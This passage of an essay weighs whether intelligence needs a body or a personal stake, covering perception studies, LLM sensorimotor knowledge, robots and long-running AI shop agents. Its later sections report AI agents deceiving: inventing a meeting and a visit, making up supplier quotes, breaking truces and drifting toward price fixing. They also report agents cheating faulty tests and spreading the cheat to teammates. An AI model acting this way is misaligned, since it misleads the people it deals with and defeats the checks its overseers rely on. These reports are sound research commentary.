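The two researchers later tested more people and partly changed their minds. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight people born without arms with 27 others. They showed clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, starting with a third of a second and adding a little more each time. The eight needed no more footage than the others. Then the researchers showed only twelve points of light at an actor's main joints. The people born without arms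 recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, against 14 for the comparison group, but did just as well with leg actions (18 against 17). One participant, also born without legs, did worse with both kinds. When the same arm actions appeared as ordinary video, the eight missed only one between them.

The most likely explanation is that imitation helps when the picture is poor. *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020) also found that people born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people or amputees in judging whether a picture showed a left or a right hand. These groups are small, and their members vary considerably. One of the eight had working hands attached just below the shoulders. But if the results hold, having moved a limb helps people understand what others do with theirs, though they can manage without that experience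 in ordinary conditions. That is evidence against a requirement in either the constitutive or the developmental sense.

### Held and Hein's kittens

The best-known evidence that a perceiver has to move comes from a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lighted carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other, which could not walk but saw much the same things. After eight weeks the researchers tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. Unlike the kittens that had walked, those that had been pulled showed no sign that they could tell the two sides apart.

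*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment in which a kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. A kitten that was too timid to move would have failed with both eyes, so timidity alone does not explain why the passengers in the earlier experiment failed.

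Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. One team suspected that the passengers had been bored, so it gave some passengers toy racing cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. The more attentive kittens learned to judge depth, so attention may matter more than walking. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* repeats earlier critics' suggestion that the original passengers perceived the drop perfectly well but had not learned to use what they saw to control their legs.

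Bermejo and colleagues separate three claims that people tend to conflate when they cite the kitten carousel experiment: that activity helps learning, that it is causally necessary for learning, and that it is part of what learning is. The experiment could at most support the second claim, that learning requires activity during development, and later experiments make even that doubtful. They also point out that a kitten moving its head is hardly passive. No experiment has shown an entirely inactive kitten learning.

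### What the human cases leave in place

Everyone in these studies had a body. The blind participants could hear, touch and walk around things, and some evidence suggests that touch partly makes up for their lack of sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that when people were asked to convey words by silent gestures, blind people gestured less than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as much for objects they could pick up. The people born without arms could see, and most of those Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested had legs. Even Madeleine could hear, and could feel that she was sitting in a wheelchair.

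The brain also adapts to blindness. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people blind from birth, the brain area that normally handles vision responds to language instead, which may give them extra capacity to process it. Blind people therefore differ from sighted people in more than their lack of visual information.

The human evidence shows that a mind can understand the physical world without sight, or without arms, but not that it could do so without every sense and limb at once. Studying a person born with no working senses wouldn't settle the question, because nobody could communicate with them.

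### What LLMs pick up from text

A text-only LLM is a much more extreme case of lacking a body than any human, but it also differs from humans in nearly every other way. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. If such a model understands the physical world, that shows that text can be enough, but not that the amount a person could read in a lifetime would be.

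Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, where bright colours help one do its job but are useless or distracting in the other. The average correlation with the answers of a separate sighted group was 0.72 for sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from colour.

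GPT-4 therefore differed from people more than people differed from each other, but not by much. Its explanations are less reassuring. When asked about the instruction manual, it began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. A blind participant instead reasoned that a manual should have one colour so that you can find it among other booklets.

Other researchers have looked for knowledge of this kind inside the networks. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and his colleagues compared a model's internal states for colour words with the way people see the colours, and found that words for similar colours tended to have similar internal states. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to the Llama 2 models and fitted a simple formula that turned the models' internal activity into latitude and longitude. The formula also worked for places they had not used to fit it, so the models had, in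 effect, a rough map of the world.

A formula like this shows that the network contains the information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Knowing where places are also has little to do with having a body. Most people learned where Australia is from an atlas, and few people would think that going there would help them understand its location better.

Xu and colleagues studied knowledge more closely tied to the body. They took about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated for two large surveys and asked four models the same questions. Seven of the rated features did not directly concern the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso. The table shows how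 many features there were on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Neither senses nor movement (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues report that the models with visual training came closer to people on features related to vision, and also on touch, which suggests that some knowledge carries over from one sense to another. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough to cover the breadth of human experience. Gemini's results in the table are a reason for caution, because it also learned from images but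 did no better than the text-only models on the senses by this measure. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images.

These ratings may also be a poor measure of understanding. How much one experiences a flower with one's torso is a strange question, and a system could give unusual answers to it while still knowing that sitting on a flower crushes it.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that the gap is surprisingly easy to reduce in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, then measured how closely its pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the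 senses, this version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had almost no correlation with human ratings (–0.08). The model can describe photographs, so it probably had information about which things people see but did not use the scale as people do. However, training it on the same sort of material in question-and-answer form hardly improved its ratings, and someone who really understood smell should be able to show it in either format. Perhaps the model partly learned to imitate the people who filled in the surveys. Either way, it improved by training on people's ratings, without a nose or hands, which fits Collins's view that a language depends on its speakers' bodies but not on each learner's.

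The difference persists in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 LLMs to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties that a concept brings to mind. It found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they anchor abstract concepts in experience. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that models do best on features such as emotion. One difference is that a rating task names the feature and asks only for a number, while a listing task requires the model to come up with the feature itself. The same study also found internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life in two of Google's Gemma 3 models, so these models have some of the relevant structure but use it differently from people. This difference is a failure to understand only if it leads to mistakes about the world, which neither kind of task tests.

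### Adding a body afterwards

A robot has to act on its knowledge, and its mistakes are easy to see. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which add motor control to a network first trained on text and images.

To build RT-2, a robot-control model introduced in 2023, Google DeepMind's engineers started with a network that could already answer questions about pictures. They had recordings of people steering a robot arm through simple tasks, each with camera images and a written instruction. Because the network could only produce text, they divided each component of a movement, such as how far the hand goes to the left or how much the gripper closes, into 256 steps. Each movement then became a short string of numbers, which the network could learn to write much as it had learned to write words. They trained it on these strings and on web material together so that it would keep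 its earlier abilities. In use, the network receives a camera image and an instruction and writes a string. The arm makes that movement, and the network receives a new image.

Some of what the network had learned from the web did help it control the arm. When the engineers asked which object would help to hammer in a nail, RT-2 picked out a rock, though no recording had shown a rock used as a hammer. In situations unlike those in the recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for an earlier model without the web training. It could apply movements it already knew to new objects, but it did not learn new movements, such as pouring or wiping, by reading about them.

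Children learn in the opposite order. Babies grasp, drop and chew things for months before they say a word, and many psychologists believe that later ideas about objects build on this experience. The objection to vision-language-action models is that a network that learned words first can only link them to movements afterwards, so what it learned about the words didn't come from handling things. It may have learned that eggs are fragile without having any sense of how an egg feels in the hand.

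A robot of this kind that became as good as a person in kitchens it had never seen would refute the developmental claim that bodily experience has to come first. It would not refute the constitutive claim, because the robot has a body. An enactivist would add that it is the wrong sort of body, since nothing in the robot keeps itself alive. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the robot might lack understanding, or it might have clumsy grippers, no sense of touch or too few recordings to learn from.

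In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. It could tidy bedrooms and clean kitchens, in tasks that took many minutes. Only about 400 hours of its training material showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, pictures and text on the web, and people's spoken instructions. When trained on recordings from about a hundred homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. This is impressive evidence that general knowledge can be combined with a modest amount of bodily practice. The model could not handle some drawer handles, which looks like a problem of control. It also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, which looks more like a failure to keep track of the task.

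### Is the gap in understanding or in motor control?

Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, separated these two kinds of failure. An LLM directed a wheeled robot, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, through parts of the task of bringing someone butter in an office. Lower-level software drove the wheels, so the model needed no dexterity. It had to, for example, work out which of several packages probably held the butter, notice that the person who asked for it had moved, and wait until they had taken it. People controlling the same robot scored 95% on average, while the best model scored 40%. The models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and understanding the people around them, and a model trained specifically for robots did no better.

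The gap at the time therefore went beyond motor control. The tested models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is today. They are still a reason not to assume that a system that can explain how a kitchen works can also find its way around one.

It is unclear how much a purely motor gap would matter. Pothos and Widdows count embodiment among the ingredients of human achievement, but they remark that we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, because nearly everyone can. By that standard, a robot that can't work a stiff drawer handle lacks a skill rather than intelligence, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that forgets why it opened the drawer.

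One could test a model's understanding directly by having it watch an unfamiliar kitchen through a camera and direct a person who follows its instructions literally. Any remaining failure would be a failure to understand the kitchen or to put that understanding into words. I expect a good current model would do well on what things are for and where people usually keep them, since blind people and text-only models both learn a great deal of this from language. It would probably do worse on details that nobody thinks to mention and on keeping track of a room as things move, but a camera supplies much of that without being a body in any strong sense. Language seems least able to supply manual skill, such as knowing how hard to grip an egg. That skill seems to need practice with something that can grip, and on the present evidence it is the only part of physical knowledge for which the case for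 a body is strong.

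## How well do AI agents keep up social roles over weeks and months?

An AI engineering consultant will never have to handle physical objects, but a firm that keeps it on for a year will expect it to remember its clients, stick to last month's decisions and work with other agents without picking up their bad habits. People who think that intelligence needs stakes or a shared past expect software to do badly at this, because it has no reason of its own to stay in the role. The first long trials have produced many failures, but their causes are often hard to identify. An agent can fail because nothing matters to it, but also because it lost a note, was trained to be too obliging or had no calendar.

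### Remembering people and commitments

Unlike a person, an LLM normally doesn't change after a year of working with a client. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and later conversations do not alter them. The model can use information about a particular client only if it is in the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Months of work produce more text than the window can hold, so engineers give an agent files for notes and a way to search them. When the client writes, the software finds notes with words or meaning similar to the message and adds them to the context window.

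Engineers could instead update the model's weights by training it further on its experiences. This is closer to how people learn, but it is slow and expensive, it can damage other abilities, and the model might reveal one client's secrets in advice to another. Notes are easier to check and correct, but an agent may not write something down, may not look for it later, or may find an outdated version.

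LongMemEval, a benchmark that Di Wu and colleagues released in 2024, tests several of these steps. It has 500 questions about a user's long series of chats with an assistant. Some require details from several chats, some concern facts that the user later changed, and some have no answer in the record, so the assistant should say that it doesn't know. The assistants of the time lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to keep track of information over many chats. Those systems are long out of date, but even a high score would not show whether an assistant can notice for itself when a question needs asking, as someone in a lasting role must, because the test always supplies the question.

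Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to keep up its role as a manager over several months. It runs a real shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs staff asked it to search its memory for its own rules. Scottish Legal News reported in *And finally… misanthropic* that staff also had to tell Luna about the earlier warnings, and that it first recommended only a formal warning. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

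A human boss would also have been annoyed, and annoyance keeps a matter in mind without any search. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that caring does roughly this, by telling an agent which of its many problems is urgent, and Luna's lapse is about the best example they could cite. But an alert that brought up the policy whenever someone clocked in late would have had the same effect. To test this, one could run a copy of Luna with only the alert added, and another without the alert whose own budget for thinking shrinks each time the shop opens late. If the alert is enough, a missing tool explains the lapse at least as well as missing stakes.

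### Running a shop

Luna's predecessor ran a much smaller shop, which consisted of a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers over Slack and paid people from Andon Labs by the hour to fill the shelves. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

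Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

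At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee objected, it claimed to have gone in person to sign a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to make deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after recording in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team, which had also never happened. Anthropic does not know what set this off. Claudius's lack of a real past looks more relevant here than in the shop's other failures, since a model trained on many accounts of people's working lives may fill gaps in its own with what people usually say. Even so, a better record of who worked at Andon Labs might have prevented the episode.

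Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that always displayed what each item had cost. The company also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened in New York and London. Anthropic thought the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes and concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Winograd also compared AI to a bureaucracy, but he did so to point out what both lack.

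The company also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to put Claudius under pressure to perform. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credit. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which made its supervision less effective than it appeared.

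Claudius did much better in the second phase than in the first, although it had no more to lose. This is fairly good evidence that most of the early losses came from the model, the tools or the procedures. Lack of stakes may explain some of them, since a shopkeeper who had bought the cubes with her own savings would presumably have checked the price. We can't tell how much the model, the tools and the procedures each contributed, because Anthropic changed them together and over time. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would separate their effects.

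The agents did not get better at dealing with customers who meant to cheat them. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. An employee persuaded Claudius to announce that a colleague named Mihir was now the company's chief executive. Futurism reports that in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agents started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Another possible explanation is that the agents had no money of their own to lose. People do guard their own money more carefully, but fraudsters still make a living by cheating them.

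### Simulated years

Real shops are too few and too slow for a proper comparison, so Andon Labs also built a simulated one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had LLM agents run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but the agents often got worse over long runs. Some misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

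A second version covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's average final balance across five runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and notes that even the top models earn a small fraction of this. Nobody seems to have tested the estimate by having a person complete the simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first, with an average of $11,182, in a variant where three models competed on the same street. The competition makes that sum hard to compare with the results of agents working alone.

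*AutoVend* (2026) extends the task to 20 machines in factories, schools, homes, shops and offices, supplied from one warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five LLM agents did worse than a simple program that reorders stock by fixed rules. Having nothing to lose doesn't easily explain the agents' failures, because the program has nothing to lose either. It had a suitable rule and applied it every day. A person who beat the agents at running a simulated vending machine wouldn't be risking anything either.

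Newer models also fail in nearly the opposite way from Claudius. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 made up rival quotes to bargain with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors over all the runs, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for the Chinese model Kimi. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model recognised that fixing prices could be illegal but later moved towards similar deals. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs. The trend has not been steady. Earlier in the year, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back.

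One agent gave away tungsten, and another refused to refund a faulty snack. Indifference is a poor explanation for these opposite failures, because neither agent had anything at stake. The agents differed in their training, their instructions, and whether their customers were colleagues on Slack or part of a simulation. The broken truces do resemble what defenders of accountability would predict of an agent that nobody can hold accountable for breaking its promises. Andon Labs could test this by telling every competitor and supplier which promises each agent had broken in earlier years, so that a bad reputation cost money. If Opus 5 then kept its truces, that would show it had been able to keep promises all along but had lacked a reason to.

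### Shops and cafés in the real world

Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent, a three-year lease on a shop, $100,000, a company card and the instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and commissioned a mural. Two people work in the shop, and Fortune (2026) reports that the lab is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's living depends on an AI's judgement alone. By September $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk, Felix Carson, who told one magazine, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

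A similar agent named Mona runs a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of Mona's first week of ordering stock, when it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off too quickly, it also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers.

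These stories are weak evidence. A reporter from the news site SFGate complained that people still have to approve Luna's decisions, so it is unclear how much of the shop's performance is Luna's. Many new shops lose money, and we have no shop on the same street with the same budget and a human manager for comparison. Mona's mistake with the eggs looks like a failure to connect what it knew about cooking with what it knew about a particular kitchen. The owner of a struggling café might have been more careful, but giving Mona a list of the kitchen's equipment would have been simpler than giving it a personal stake in the outcome.

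### Cooperating with other agents

Researchers first studied cooperation between LLMs with games that the same two players repeat. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues had models play ten rounds at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. GPT-4 played this well on the whole, but after a single betrayal it never cooperated again, even if its partner cooperated in every later round. In a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, people often take turns, while GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. It did better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it had some of the ability but was not using it. Ten rounds is a very short relationship, and GPT-4 is now an outdated model.

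More recent experiments put agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Code could pass only by a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents in a team could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

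| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents could also start cheating without an example to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the others did. Honest agents could slow this down. In one experiment, a single unchallenged cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest teammate and 2 after a second warning.

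People can be influenced in the same way. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time, and much less often if even one actor gave the right answer. Warnings had a similar effect in Vaid's teams. Asch's students risked their standing with the others in the room, and many said afterwards that they had not wanted to stand out. Stakes can therefore make people copy a group as well as resist it. Vaid offers two simpler explanations for the agents' behaviour, that the accepted cheat showed them cheating was allowed and that it showed them how to do it.

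One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never joined in the cheating, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It had no more at stake than the other models, so the most likely reason is how Anthropic trained it. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites another study in which an earlier one readily copied cheats.

A shared past can change how agents behave on their next job. In experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then met a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%, so notes passed on much less of the effect than the conversation did. Relying on notes may therefore limit the spread of cheating, but it may also lose useful lessons,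 such as what Claudius learned about discounts. A firm that wants its agents to have a history should expect them to carry over both.

### Nobody's job

A team can fail even when every member does as asked. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on jobs where safety and money conflict. In one, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both with the patients they had, so they had to decide which goal to favour.

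Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for a single copy of the model. The gap was around 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A model's performance alone is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave, and so is its teams' performance on a different job.

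Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis job and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents, and controlling for these behaviours removed 84% of the difference between them. The link was weaker for the news articles. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Teams improved most when one programmer was named safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

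The best-known human case is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard one of the others have what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it was over, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening. Many who stayed put were trembling, so they were not indifferent. These students had feelings, reputations and a shared campus and still showed the same weakness, so it would be odd to blame a lack of stakes when AI agents show it.

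The safety lead faced no penalty for failing and had no reputation to protect, yet an instruction that made safety its job largely restored what the single agent had done. Following that instruction meant looking for problems that nobody had pointed out and fixing other agents' mistakes, which is most of what an employer wants from a responsible colleague. Philosophers who tie responsibility to blame would say that the lead only followed orders, and they may be right. All the agents in this study were versions of Claude, and each project was short. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires stakes should ask whether a safety lead would still be checking in the sixth month if nothing had gone wrong for five. One could find out by hiding a fault late in a very long project and comparing a lead that reread its duties every morning with one that didn't.

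### Being trusted by one person

Companion chatbots have the most personal of these roles, and some users keep up the relationship for years. People tired of the early ones quickly. In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that ran mostly on hand-written rules, seven times over three weeks, and felt less friendship towards it over time. LLMs hold people's interest better. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

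An AI companion's continuity also depends on the company that runs it. In February 2023 the makers of the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play overnight. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, mourned the old one and thought less of the new one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Both disruptions came from the companies' decisions, not from chatbots forgetting users or behaving badly, so better memory or more caring chatbots would not have prevented them. A promise to keep a model available for ten years would do more to solve the problem.

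Macrine argues that evolution primed people to assume that fluent speech comes from an agent, something that keeps itself alive, can be harmed and persists through time. This may explain why they become attached. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* reviews an experiment in which infants of about a year old watched an adult chat with a box covered in brown fur that beeped back in turn. Studies like this suggest that infants already take the ability to converse as a sign of an agent, even in something that looks like no animal they know.

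Macrine predicts from this that people's responses will depend on how many of the old signals a system gives off, whatever they believe about it. Telling users that a chatbot has no inner life should therefore change their questionnaire answers more than their behaviour. She concludes that designers should change the interface instead of trying to educate users. An experiment could test the prediction by keeping a chatbot's fluency the same and varying whether it mentions last week's conversation or says that it might be switched off, while reminding everyone that it feels nothing. The experiment would need care, because a chatbot that remembers your sister's operation is also more useful, and people may come back for that reason alone.

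The reactions to Replika and GPT-4o fit Macrine's hypothesis, since users treated a product as a continuous being until an update made that impossible. They are also compatible with ordinary attachment to something familiar, like the grief people have felt when a radio serial ended. In either case, users' trust is not evidence that a chatbot is reliable. If Macrine is right, users will tend to assume wrongly that a chatbot has something to lose by letting them down, and the more fluent it is, the more likely they are to make this mistake.

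### Giving an agent something to lose

Some simulations already include a kind of death. Fortune (2026) described small societies of AI agents that were meant to run for 15 days. Agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash stayed alive but committed 683 crimes in that time, including robberies. Those based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini committed only two crimes, but their society lasted just seven days because they neglected their own survival. The difference between the two societies is in the models. Dying presumably mattered no more to the Gemini agents than to the GPT-5-mini agents, so a lack of stakes doesn't explain why only the GPT-5-mini society died out.

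A better experiment would run one model in many copies of the same simulated shop, with the same notes, tools and accounts in each. In the first group, a bad month would permanently reduce what the agent could do, for example by shortening its context window, and bankruptcy would end the run for good. The second group would read the same warnings but never suffer the losses, to test whether an agent tries harder just because it is told that its future depends on it. The third group would face no losses but would have to reread its policies and promises every morning. If the first group did best over a simulated year, real losses would have improved performance in a way that threats and reminders did not.

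Even that test might be unfair to the stakes view, since an agent with fixed weights can learn from a loss only by making a note of it. In the experiments by Man, Damasio and Neven, damage changed how the networks learned, so a full test would have to update the model's weights after bad months. The experimenters should count broken promises as well as profits, because Opus 5 lied to suppliers and withheld refunds when only a number was at stake, and an agent that stood to lose its memory might well behave worse.

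## Can a system that can be copied and reset be held to account?

An agent can also break a promise without a motive. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent on Monday that her new kettle leaks, and the agent promises her a refund. That night the shop restores the agent to a version it saved the week before. On Tuesday she writes again and reaches a copy with the same name and underlying model but no record of the conversation. It tells her that the shop doesn't refund kettles. The copy isn't lying, and the agent that made the promise is no longer running anywhere.

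The customer will want to know who made the promise, who can explain it and who can honour it. A human shop assistant would usually have made the promise herself and could explain it, and her employer would pay. With the agent, each question may have a different answer.

### Who made the promise?

The model is a poor candidate because it may be serving thousands of other shops at the same moment, promising refunds to some customers and refusing others. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) instead treat an agent as what developers build on top of a model: a history of interactions, some data, some tools and the code that connects them. That fits the example better, since these things made the system this shop's agent. But the reset removed Monday from the history, so on Tuesday the customer is dealing with an agent that shares parts with the one that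 made the promise and isn't quite the same.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, imagines two AI neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, who each pay for a backup once a year in case something destroys them. Suppose Shriya borrows your ladder in October and is restored in November from a backup made in January. She won't remember borrowing it, but most people would probably still ask her to return it. Schwitzgebel thinks our present ideas about identity and death don't fit such beings, and one might say that the restored Shriya is only partly the same person. But a court would find that answer hard to use, because it has to decide whether or not she owes you a ladder.

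Copying makes the promise easier to explain in one respect. If the shop kept Monday's version of the agent, engineers could restore it and send it the customer's message a hundred more times, which nobody can do with a shop assistant. If nearly every run promised a refund, the cause would probably be the model or its instructions. Monday's promise was a fluke if only one run did. This test shows what caused the promise, but the customer may have wanted the agent's reasons. The copy could read a transcript and offer some, but it would be reconstructing them.

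A Canadian tribunal has decided a very similar dispute over who makes the promise good. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88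 in damages.

On that reasoning, it wouldn't have mattered if Air Canada had since reset or replaced the chatbot. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to fault. The airline chose to answer customers through a chatbot, and they had no reason to trust it less than the rest of the website.

### Can software have a past of its own?

Even if the shop always pays, whether the agent could ever be answerable too is a separate question. Belrose (2026), who used to study how AI models work internally, gives a reason to doubt it in *AIs are not people*. Belrose argues that living things exist irreversibly. They keep accumulating experiences and forgetting old ones, and nobody can pause them or restore them from a backup. People can copy, reset and rerun software as often as they like. Belrose concludes that AI can never be conscious or have moral status, but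 sets no limit on how intelligent it could become. The argument isn't mainly about accountability, but it bears on the kettle example, because a shop assistant who regrets a promise can't be reset to how she was before she made it, as software can.

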